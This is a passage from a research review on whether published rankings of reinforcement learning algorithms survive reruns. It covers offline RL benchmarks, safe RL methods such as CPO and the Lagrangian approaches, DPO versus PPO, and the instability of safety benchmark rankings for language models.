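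In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on problems of one difficulty level, and tested all five on every level. The average scores were almost the same, but models trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones. A ranking by average score would not have shown this, so they recommend reporting results by difficulty.

Difficulty is hard to measure, however, if researchers define it by how often a model succeeds. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined a set of maths prompts that earlier work had called unlearnable because models sometimes solved them but hardly improved with training. In five new training runs, rewards on these prompts rose about a third as fast as on prompts labelled learnable, so the earlier work was right about the slow learning but overstated it by calling the prompts unlearnable.

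The set of prompts was much less stable than the effect. The original rule excluded any prompt with no reward in at least one of the five runs, which left 74 prompts. Excluding only prompts with no reward in all five runs left 228. A missing reward is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 10% success rate on a prompt gives eight wrong answers in a row 43% of the time. The model solved 116 of the 218 prompts excluded for having no reward at least once in 128 later attempts.

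Chakma and colleagues also tested one trained model twice. Each test produced a set of hard prompts, and the two sets differed about 81% as much as sets from separately trained models did, so most of the apparent difference between training seeds came from variation between test runs. With 8 to 16 attempts per prompt, the overlap between repeated sets was only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical sets. They estimate that reaching an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per prompt.

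## How often rankings change: the counts compared

The best way to find out how often reruns overturn rankings would be to draw published comparisons at random, rerun each one and count the changes. Literature searches found no such study for reinforcement learning. The existing counts come from claims that researchers chose to rerun, or from experiments they designed themselves. These counts show how often rankings changed under particular conditions, and they cannot be used to calculate a rate for the whole field.

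### Why there is no overall rate

Researchers could easily draw a sample of papers to test. Jordan and colleagues found 188 reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, set aside 44 that were mainly theoretical, and counted 131 among the rest that compared at least two methods on a benchmark. Researchers would need to rerun the comparisons in about 56 of those 131 papers to estimate the share of wrong rankings among them to within 10 percentage points.

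The reruns would take a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so comparing two algorithms takes more than 2,000. The largest study of rankings in offline learning, by Omi and colleagues, used nearly a million processor-hours, or about 42,000 days, which is enough for roughly 20 such Atari comparisons. Many papers use tasks that need less computing, but rerunning some of them would still require rebuilding missing code and data.

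Simulation can supply random draws, but only from a single experiment. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) randomly drew 10,000 simulated papers, all comparing the same four algorithms on the same six small tasks.

A larger count of real papers covers machine learning as a whole, not just reinforcement learning. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) analysed attempts to reproduce 255 papers. According to *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024), 63.5% of the attempts succeeded, all without the original authors' code. The papers were not a random sample.

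The 36.5% failure rate also doesn't measure how often rankings changed. Where no better test was available, Raff accepted a result within 10% of the published number. Suppose a paper reports 70 for its new algorithm and 66 for the baseline, and a rerun gives 64 and 68. Both scores pass the test even though the ranking has reversed.

*CORE-Bench* (2024) reports that, of 28 papers in a 2022 reproducibility challenge with both code and data available, 10 (36%) were only partially reproduced. The closeness to Raff's figure is a coincidence, because Raff counted attempts that used no original code. The 10 include a paper whose main hypothesis held up but whose best accuracy did not.

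### JumpStart: ten algorithms on 114 datasets

Omi and colleagues measured several causes of changed rankings in one experiment, JumpStart, using ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. BC is behaviour cloning, and BCP clones only the better recordings. BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC estimate the value of actions. DT, ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy use larger networks of the kinds that generate text and images.

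All ten algorithms ran on 57 datasets with continuous actions, such as the MuJoCo bodies and mazes, and five also ran on 57 Atari datasets. Omi and colleagues tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for nearly every combination of algorithm and dataset, producing 162,864 trained policies. The best settings did not cluster at the edges of the ranges searched, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

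Across 49 shared datasets in this experiment, IQL ranked below BCQ before tuning and above it afterward, on both the IQM and the optimality gap (the average amount by which scores fall short of the expert's). The untuned order comes from new runs of the original code, with three seeds each and the settings that its creators recommended or the closest published ones. Because that order does not come from a published table, the result does not overturn a published ranking. It shows that a researcher who relied on recommended settings would have reported a different order from one who tuned.

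Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or in 83% after they removed outlying settings. But this comparison depends on how bad the worst settings are. The search covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, and nobody would publish results from the worst of these. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting and the choice of seed affected scores about equally, so comparing two well-tuned algorithms still requires many seeds.

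Tuning also takes more trials to settle a ranking than to find a good policy. On the continuous tasks, most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking kept moving towards its final order after that. A team that stops tuning when scores level off may therefore stop too early to rank the algorithms. On Atari, the ranking settled sooner, mostly within 10 to 25 trials.

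The choice of datasets could change the winner even after full tuning. ACT came first across all 57 continuous datasets. Omi and colleagues then drew 2,000 random subsets of each of four sizes. Another algorithm came first under both summary statistics in 24.7% of subsets with 10 datasets, 23.8% with 12, 20.8% with 15 and 15.5% with 20. With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. These sizes are realistic, since the paper that introduced DT used 12 continuous datasets.

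All these rates are far below the 90% expected from a random ranking, so even ten datasets are quite informative. But a subset of 20 makes up more than a third of the full suite it is compared with, so two suites with no datasets in common would disagree more often.

These rates apply to datasets chosen without looking at the scores. Among the same 8,000 subsets, Omi and colleagues found some of 10 or 12 datasets in which ACT ranked first, others in which DT did, and others in which BCQ did, each by a clear margin. Someone who chose the datasets after seeing the scores could therefore produce at least three different winners.

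Omi and colleagues also grouped the continuous datasets by the source of their recordings: people, scripted controllers, trained agents, agents combined with planners, or policies that imitate other recordings. Four different algorithms came first across the five groups. Kendall's tau between the groups' rankings averaged about 0.17, so about 41% of pairs of algorithms changed order. Random groups of the same sizes had a tau of about 0.26, or 37% of pairs reversed. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the small size of the groups, four of which contain only four to eight datasets. The source of the recordings adds four or five percentage points, though Omi and colleagues call the agreement unusually poor.

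Another of their tests comes closest to using a leaderboard to choose an algorithm for a new problem. They left out one family of tasks at a time and ranked the algorithms on the rest. The top three included the best algorithm for 47.4% of the omitted datasets, compared with 30% for three algorithms picked at random. A model that also used features such as data source and episode length raised this to 63.2%.

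### The rates side by side

The table lists these counts and the main counts from the other reruns. Where a study reports only Kendall's tau, the rate is the share of reversed pairs calculated from tau, assuming no ties.

| What was rerun | Unit counted | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson and colleagues: four algorithms on six small tasks, three runs per setting | Simulated paper on one task | Any pair out of order | 27% on average (7% to 54%) |
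| Omi and colleagues: tuned algorithms trained again with new seeds | Pair of algorithms | Reversed | 3% by IQM, 8.5% by optimality gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues: four Atari comparisons with uncertainty included | Comparison | Reversed or no clear order | 4 of 4 |
| Engstrom and colleagues: PPO and TRPO with matching additions | Comparison on one task | PPO's lead gone or reversed | 4 of 6 |
| Hundal and colleagues: DDPG tuning study with other code | Conclusion | Clear winner became one of several equals | 2 of 3 |
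| Van Hasselt and colleagues: SimPLe against a retuned Rainbow | Atari game | Net loss of wins for SimPLe | 13 of 26, or 7 of 26 for the improved SimPLe |
| Formanek and colleagues: simple baselines in offline multi-agent learning | Dataset | Baseline matches or beats the best published score | 35 of 47 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues: language models trained from R1-Distill | Released model | No robust gain over the starting model | 4 of 5 |
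| Omi and colleagues: random subsets of 57 datasets | Subset | Different winner from the full suite | 24.7% (10 datasets) to 15.5% (20) |
| Omi and colleagues: rankings from different sources of recordings | Pair of algorithms | Reversed | About 41% |
| Omi and colleagues: overall top three on a new family of tasks | Dataset | Best algorithm missing | 53% |
| Li: five training methods at two model sizes | Pair of algorithms | Reversed | 9 of 10 |
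| Hessel and colleagues: Rainbow and six relatives under two starting conditions | Pair of algorithms | Reversed | 3 of 21 |

The available counts only partly show how often rankings change, and the frequency depends on the cause. Ranking four algorithms on one small task with three runs per setting gives the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The top algorithm on a benchmark of 10 to 20 offline datasets differs from the top algorithm on a larger benchmark in about 15% to 25% of cases. When researchers have singled out a published lead and rerun the comparison with matched code or a better baseline, the lead has more often than not disappeared or reversed.

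### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The same change in a ranking can produce very different rates. If the top two of ten algorithms swap places and nothing else changes, only one of the 45 pairs has reversed, or about 2%. But the ranking has failed completely if it is judged by its winner, or if one misplaced pair is enough to count as failure, as in the simulated papers.

The more results a paper reports, the more likely it is to contain at least one with a problem. If each baseline score had an independent one-in-ten chance of being too low and each paper reported ten, about 65% of papers would contain at least one score that was too low. In research on graph-structured data, for example, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers examined include at least one result for which another paper had already recorded a significantly better value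 with the same method. On any one dataset, at most 29.6% of individual results had this problem.

A weak baseline is also a reason to doubt a ranking, but it doesn't prove the ranking wrong. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a review of 76 papers that reported solving differential equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. Sixty of them understated the standard methods' performance, though some of those may still have been right about which method was faster.

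Pooling the counts would not help either, because drawing another 2,000 subsets takes almost no compute, and the pooled rate would mostly reflect whichever study ran the largest simulation. Giving every row equal weight would make three conclusions about DDPG count as much as 47 datasets, even though a result of two out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

Even the 47 datasets contain less information than 47 independent ones would. They come from only three papers, and a paper with one badly implemented baseline is likely to have low baseline scores on many datasets at once. Treating the datasets as independent gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 87% for 35 out of 47, which is too narrow.

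The counts also cover different outcomes. The 35 datasets include ties, the four Atari comparisons combine reversals with gaps that disappeared, and the language-model row compares each model with its own starting point. Any yes-or-no count also depends on where the threshold is set. For example, *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning papers, gives 7 out of 10 to an honest rerun that lands just outside the required range. A simple count would record that rerun as a failure.

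### Which way selection pushes the rates

Researchers are more likely to spend months rerunning a result if they already doubt it, and a reversal makes a better paper than a confirmation. Both raise the published rate of reversals. The four Atari comparisons are an extreme example of this selection. Agarwal and colleagues discuss them to illustrate the problem, so the rate of four out of four can't be used to estimate how often rankings change in other Atari papers.

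Some researchers chose what to rerun for reasons other than a suspicious result. Agarwal and colleagues chose their five Atari 100k algorithms as representative of influential work. Hundal and colleagues chose the DDPG study because it followed good evaluation practice, and Formanek and colleagues considered their five papers a fair sample of the field. These reasons make it less likely that they deliberately targeted doubtful results, but a handful of well-known papers is not a random sample.

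Other kinds of selection lower the rate. Someone who cannot get a published algorithm to work often cannot tell whether the paper or their own code is at fault, and may drop the project without reporting the failure. Papers with missing code or data are rarely rerun. In the 2022 challenge, 16 of the 44 submissions covered papers without complete code and data. Pineau and colleagues add that authors who know their results will hold up may be more willing to help someone reproduce them.

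Databases that accept every outcome reduce this problem. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz et al., 2020) describes one built for teaching, with 57 reproductions of 24 papers. About 40% of the reproductions succeeded and about 40% failed, and only five were private. However, the reproducers judged the outcomes themselves and many were students, so some failures may be due to their own mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of which rankings to rerun and which results to publish can change the overturn rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 published rankings are wrong, a true rate of 20%. Researchers rerun 40% of the wrong rankings and 10% of the right ones, which makes 80 of each. If they publish every result, 50% of the published reruns overturn a ranking. If they publish all the confirmations but only half of the failures, the share is 33%. If they publish all the failures but only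 a quarter of the confirmations, it is 80%.

Selection probably inflates the rates in the rows about published claims on balance, since most of those reruns appeared in papers whose main message was that something had gone wrong. The rates for simulated papers, new seeds and random subsets don't have this problem, and they are much lower, with averages from 3% to 27%. But those experiments also changed less, and none of them gave a neglected baseline its first proper tuning, so selection can't explain the whole difference.

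### Close contests and large gaps

Many rank changes occur between algorithms that were nearly tied. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets in JumpStart, seven of the ten algorithms have an interquartile mean between 1.017 and 1.035, where 1 is the average return of the recordings. The margins of error range from 0.026 to 0.047, so the results give little basis for ranking these seven.

Such changes often make little difference to scores. The overall top three did not include the best algorithm for more than half of the new datasets, but the best of the three scored only 0.09 lower on average than the best algorithm.

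Smaller gaps take more seeds to confirm. *What Broke & Why* measured a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 percentage points when training language models. At that level of variation, it calculates that a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99. With three seeds per method, the wrong-order formula gives the worse method an 11% chance of coming out ahead when the gap is 5 points, 23% when it is 3 points, 31% when it is 2 points, and less than 1% when it is 10 points.

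When the gap between two algorithms is large, chance won't reverse their ranking, but a change of tasks still can. On Atari, CQL has an IQM of 0.91 and BCQ has 0.05, a gap too large for new seeds to reverse. On the continuous tasks, however, CQL came last of ten algorithms, while BCQ came first on the point-maze datasets. CQL's original code had scored about the same, so a programming mistake probably doesn't explain the result. Large gaps can also come from faults in the comparison, as with the DeepSpeed bug that made supervised fine-tuning look worse than its rivals.

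### Rankings that held

Several orders survived a serious attempt to change them:

- In JumpStart, Omi and colleagues ranked the algorithms on the continuous tasks by their best quarter of settings, then again with one good setting and five new seeds per dataset. Tau between the two rankings was 0.94 for the IQM and 0.83 for the optimality gap.
- SPR kept its lead over DrQ on Atari 100k when Agarwal and colleagues trained both 100 times per game and tested DrQ under standard settings.
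- Rainbow came first among its relatives under both starting conditions on Atari.
- PPO's update rule beat rules with no limit on policy changes on all five MuJoCo tasks, in shared code.
- A batch size of 128 beat 64 and 32 for DDPG in both libraries, the one conclusion of three that Hundal and colleagues confirmed.
- On 12 of the 47 offline multi-agent datasets, the best published algorithm stayed ahead of the simple baselines.

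The four algorithms in the simulated papers also have a stable order when the tasks are combined. Patterson and colleagues used three runs per task to choose one setting per algorithm for all six tasks, then scored that setting with 250 runs. The order was the same in all 10,000 simulated papers, with the two simpler algorithms, ESARSA and QLearning, ahead of DeepQ and DQN. The 250 runs removed most of the noise from the final scores, so this mainly shows that three runs were enough to choose the settings. When they chose the settings on only two of the six tasks, the order became very unstable, even with 100 runs per setting.

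The same procedure confirmed a claim that two algorithms do not differ. DDPG originally explored with noise in which each random push resembled the one before. Later papers switched to independent noise and noted no loss in performance, but gave no evidence. Patterson and colleagues compared the two on 28 simulated control tasks with 30 runs each and found no meaningful difference overall, although the original noise did better on 10 tasks.

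A few well-chosen tasks can also preserve a ranking. *Atari-5* (2022) selects five games whose scores predict an algorithm's median over the full Atari suite. On results from a later paper that was not used in the selection, the five games gave largely the same ranking as the full suite. The predicted medians were too low by a similar proportion for each algorithm, about 20%. Random subsets of JumpStart's datasets were less reliable, perhaps because nobody had selected them for this purpose.

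The five games are less useful for finding where algorithms differ. Hundal and colleagues found that the subsets proposed in *Atari-5* would have missed six of the nine games on which their three good PPO programs scored differently.

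## Can rankings of safety methods be trusted?

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning train agents to earn reward while limiting the harm they do. They rank their algorithms much as other researchers do, but a wrong ranking could lead someone to put the less safe method on a real robot.

Most benchmarks express safety as a second number, the cost, which the environment reports at every step alongside the reward. The cost might be 1 if the robot touches a fragile object and 0 otherwise. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

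maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the average return, J_C is the average total cost of an episode, and d is the cost limit. If d is 25 and an episode has 1,000 steps, the robot may spend 25 steps per episode in unsafe contact. The limit applies only to the average, so single episodes can go far over it.

### Two ways to keep within a limit

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price. They train the policy to maximise

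J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the amount of reward the agent gives up for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.01, d is 25, and the average cost in four successive rounds is 65, 45, 25 and 15. The multiplier goes to 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. It is at its highest when the cost has just reached the limit, so the agent keeps cutting cost and ends up well below it.

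*CSPO* (2026) describes λ as accumulating past violations, so the agent has to break the limit before λ can rise. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) therefore considers the method a poor choice when safety during training is crucial. A later variant, PID Lagrangian, also reacts to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast it is changing, which dampens the swings.

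Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a method without a running price. At each update, their algorithm, CPO, looks for the best small change to the policy that it predicts will keep the cost within the limit. They prove that the cost after an exact update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest allowed change to the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost from any one situation. Costs are discounted here.

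CPO's guarantee is weak at common settings. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 100, so every policy satisfies the guarantee. Experiments are needed to determine whether CPO stays within a limit in practice.

### One task, three limits, three winners

Each method has two scores, so researchers need a rule for ranking methods. The usual rule places every method that breaks the limit, d, below every method that keeps it, then ranks by return within each group. The order therefore depends on the value of d.

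In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained several methods with a cost limit of 25. The table gives three of their results for a simulated humanoid that has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. CRPO updates the policy to increase reward when the cost is within the limit and to reduce cost when it isn't. PPOLag is the Lagrangian method built on PPO, and PPOCost subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward.

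| Method | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 2,824 | 29.0 |
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 |
| PPOCost | 2,221 | 1.0 |

PPOLag has the best return of the methods that meet the limit of d = 25. If d falls to 10, PPOLag exceeds the limit and PPOCost ranks first. If d rises to 30, CRPO ranks first.

The swapped ranking holds for someone choosing among these finished policies, but it doesn't show which method would win if all of them were trained with a limit of 10. PPOCost would produce the same policy because its training doesn't use the limit. PPOLag would learn a more cautious one. Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that it adapted each time. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced its return much more than raising the limit from 25 to 35 increased it, so PPOLag might lose its 222-point lead at a limit of 10.

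### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

The longest-running dispute over rankings in this field is between CPO and the Lagrangian methods. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian baseline on two kinds of task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay in a narrower safe zone. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. They used 5 or 10 seeds and gave the baseline the same kind of policy update as CPO. CPO settled close to the limit without giving up return. The baseline often overshot the limit or overcorrected.

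Results can also be sensitive to the size of the penalty for unsafe behavior. In the Circle task, a four-legged robot trained with a fixed penalty weight of 1 heavily violated the safety constraints, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

Two years later, the ranking was different on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite in which simulated robots move through cluttered arenas. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, tested both approaches on the suite's 18 constrained tasks with three seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives averages relative to plain PPO, which ignores cost. "Excess cost" is the amount above the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

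| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but was far over the limit, so it ranks below both. It was also the least safe of the three during training, where it was supposed to have the advantage. Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier result.

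Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large over 18 tasks. Inexperience with CPO doesn't explain it either, since Achiam is an author of both papers. But the rerun changed the tasks, the code and the size of the networks. It also left out a part of CPO that predicts danger and raises the cost before the robot reaches it. CPO nearly kept to the limit without that part in the 2017 experiments, so its absence probably doesn't explain the whole failure. The rerun did not include the original benchmark tasks, so the 2017 order may still be right for Circle and Gather. Ray and colleagues infer that their own tasks are harder.

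Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, offer a way to separate the effects of the code from those of the tasks. They rebuilt and extended Safety Gym, then ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the same ten tasks with three code libraries, including OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and their own SafePO, again with a cost limit of 25. Their overall score divides a method's average return relative to PPO by its average cost relative to the limit.

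| Library | CPO: tasks within limit | TRPO-Lagrangian: tasks within limit | CPO: overall score | TRPO-Lagrangian: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 6 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 3 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 5 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

CPO leads TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO and trails it in the other two, but this apparent effect of the code depends on a single task. On the humanoid speed task in SafePO, TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost 2.38 times the limit. Without that task, TRPO-Lagrangian leads CPO by 0.57 to 0.48. The overall score is also a doubtful way to rank methods that must stay within a limit, because halving a cost that is already within the limit doubles the score.

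The results are much more consistent when grouped by type of task. Four of the ten are navigation tasks from the original Safety Gym, in which simple robots drive to goals or press buttons. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost on all four in all three libraries, and CPO broke the cost limit every time, so the 2019 finding holds on these tasks with other people's code. On the six speed-limit tasks in SafePO, CPO stayed within the cost limit every time, while TRPO-Lagrangian did so only four times.

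Results for Doggo, a four-legged robot, come closer to conflicting. Ray and colleagues found that CPO's excess cost on the Doggo tasks was slightly higher than PPO's. In SafePO, CPO stayed within the cost limit on three of four Doggo tasks and had a lower cost than TRPO-Lagrangian on all four. But the tasks only partly overlap, and the newer suite uses a rebuilt simulator, so even here nobody has repeated the same test.

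Descriptions of the field have been slow to reflect the rerun's results. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents CPO as an improvement on the basic Lagrangian method because it makes each update safe. That fairly describes what CPO was designed to do, but it would mislead a reader choosing a method for a navigation task.

### Do the newer suites agree?

Two rankings conflict only if they include the same methods and test them under the same conditions, and suites for safe reinforcement learning rarely meet both requirements. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built every safety method on TRPO with the same network, so that only the safety part differed. This is a good design for comparing safety parts. However, GUARD and CRAX each cover seven safe algorithms, and none match exactly. The closest pair is two Lagrangian methods, one built on TRPO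 and the other on PPO. SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 suite that Tomilin and colleagues list alongside their own, consists of operations research problems, and there is no obvious reason to expect a ranking from simulated robots to hold there.

Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX share three methods. One of them, FOCOPS, finds the best small policy change that stays within the limit, then fits the network to it. The table counts the tasks on which each method kept to a limit of 25.

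| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (26 tasks) | CRAX (8 tasks at 3 levels of difficulty) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19 | 23 |
| PID Lagrangian | 15 | 19 |
| FOCOPS | 12 | 20 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliable method in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS swap places, but most of the failures in CRAX are only slightly over the cost limit of 25, with average costs such as 25.1 or 25.3. With a 10% tolerance, which raises the limit to 27.5, PID Lagrangian passes all 24 CRAX tests and FOCOPS passes 23, so the order is the same as in Safety-Gymnasium.

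Tomilin and colleagues name P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest methods in CRAX. P3O adds a penalty for breaking the limit and raises its weight for as long as the violation continues. With ten seeds per method, P3O had the best return among the safe methods in 8 of the 24 tests, FOCOPS in 6 and CRPO in 3. A tolerance of 10% would change the winner in four tests and make the counts 7 for P3O, 6 for FOCOPS and 5 for CRPO. One of P3O's wins also means very little. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, P3O won with a return of 0.1, while PPO without a limit had a return of 15.6.

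FOCOPS's lead over PPOLag depends partly on tuning. CRAX uses settings from an existing library, including a PPO clipping range of 0.3, and FOCOPS doesn't clip. Tomilin and colleagues also tried other values on three tasks, with three seeds each. The table gives average returns, with average costs in brackets.

| Task | FOCOPS | PPOLag, clipping range 0.3 | PPOLag, clipping range 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
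| Point Goal | 36.8 (24.8) | 33.9 (23.8) | 37.2 (24.9) |
| Point Push | 50.3 (24.2) | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| Reacher Reach | 112.9 (24.3) | 38.0 (25.6) | 108.7 (24.3) |

FOCOPS is ahead on all three tasks in the first comparison. Changing one PPO setting puts PPOLag far ahead on Point Push and leaves the two methods close on the other two tasks. FOCOPS also improved with its own best settings and longer training, reaching 71 on Point Push and 131 on Reacher Reach. The default ranking is therefore a poor guide to how the tuned methods compare. Unequally tuned baselines cause the same problem in other parts of the field.

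Counting safety during training changes the order again. Tomilin and colleagues compared P3O, FOCOPS and the two Lagrangian methods on the easiest level. P3O had the highest average learning speed but also the largest total violation on every task except one. On the humanoid speed task, its average overshoot during training was larger than the cost limit itself. This matters for training on a physical robot, though not in a simulator.

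### DPO and PPO

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful and less harmful. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The older approach trains a reward model to predict these choices and then uses PPO to raise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs no reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers by minimising

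−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π and π₀ are their probabilities under the trained and starting models, β is a setting, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. At the start, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.63.

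Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, reported that it matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues. In 2024, Xu and colleagues improved PPO, partly with larger batches and normalised advantages, and reported that it beat DPO. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO did better that year, but by no more than 2.5 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in general tests. Better preference data improved their results by up to 8 points.

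The first change in ranking is consistent with an undertuned baseline, a common problem. The later gaps are small enough that other conditions, such as model size, could affect the order. The comparison of post-training methods in one program showed that model size mattered for DPO and supervised fine-tuning, but it did not settle the order of DPO and PPO. Showing that either DPO or PPO is generally safer would require tuning both and testing them at several model sizes.

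### Six orders of three language models

Even in a careful comparison of training methods, the choice of safety test settings can decide the ranking. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks related to alignment. It varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, using only values with some precedent in published work or common testing software. This gave 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

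The last column of the table shows the largest share of settings that put any two of the three models in their less common order. This share can't exceed 50%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Settings per model | Orders reached | Largest minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 48 | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 48 | 4 of 6 | 44% |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate speech | 48 | 5 of 6 | 35% |
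| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 48 | 6 of 6 | 29% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotypes | 12 | 3 of 6 | 25% |

On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible orders of the three models without using an unusual setting. One of these orders appears only when the models answer with fairly high randomness. The six orders are not necessarily equally common. XSTest has a smaller minority share than TruthfulQA, where results are split almost evenly on which of two models ranks higher.

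Some of the instability comes from mixing two scoring methods. One scores the answer the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. On TruthfulQA, all 12 settings produce the same order when only probabilities are used, but written answers alone still produce four different orders. The tests also have only about 295 questions each, so one question is worth about a third of a percentage point, and models with nearly equal scores easily change places.

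Li and colleagues rank three finished models, not training methods. The models differ in data, size and developer, so the study provides no evidence about whether DPO is safer than PPO. The study is still relevant to that dispute because researchers who compare training methods use the same kinds of benchmark and have to choose the same settings.

### From unstable rankings to safety claims

Taken together, the reruns suggest an argument against relying on a single published ranking of safety methods:

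1. Safety rankings rest on the same practices as other rankings in reinforcement learning.
2. Rankings produced in this way often fail when the gaps are small.
3. Rare failures and the need to score two things at once add further noise.
4. So one paper's ranking is weak evidence that one method is safer than another.

The first premise is mostly true. Ray and colleagues used three seeds and tuned by hand, and they warn that their scores may not be the best each method can achieve. Researchers who introduce a method also usually run the competing methods themselves. But some comparisons show signs of more care. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both chose PID Lagrangian baselines because they are stronger than plain Lagrangian ones. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization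 for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapted all its baselines from one library, OmniSafe. This makes the code more uniform, but any fault in OmniSafe's version of a method would still count against that method.

Safe reinforcement learning, like the rest of the field, provides direct evidence for the second premise. When Tomilin and colleagues used three seeds, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score, and the order of the methods was unclear. The margin fell to 22% with five seeds, but on the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with twenty. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. These results, like the other counts of overturned rankings, don't show how often rankings in published safety papers are overturned.

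The third premise has the strongest support, at least for failures that are both rare and serious. Suppose method A fails in 1% of episodes and method B in 2%. The number of episodes per method needed to detect the difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Tomilin and colleagues average each policy's results over 128 episodes, which is plenty for measuring typical returns. But with that many episodes per method, B would show fewer failures than A about 17% of the time and the same number about 18%.

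Even 2,300 episodes are enough only if failures are independent. If all the episodes come from one trained policy, they measure that policy and not the method. Failures also tend to cluster in bad runs. With 128 episodes per run and a correlation of only 0.01 between episodes from the same run, each method needs about 5,200 episodes, or 41 training runs.

Average cost can hide such failures. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode has the same average as one with a cost of zero in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2%. Both averages are within a limit of 25, but the second policy would appear to exceed it in about a quarter of 128-episode tests.

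Scoring return and cost together adds noise because many methods aim for a cost exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and two methods each have a true average cost of 25. Each method's measured cost will fall under the limit about half the time. In about half of comparisons, exactly one method will pass, and it will win whatever their returns are. This happened on the easiest version of Point Goal in CRAX, where FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPOLag, which had a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9.

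Rankings of safety methods are unreliable when the methods perform similarly, and even less reliable when the methods differ mainly in how often they fail badly. This doubt doesn't extend to every claim in a safety paper.

### Large effects and fixed limits

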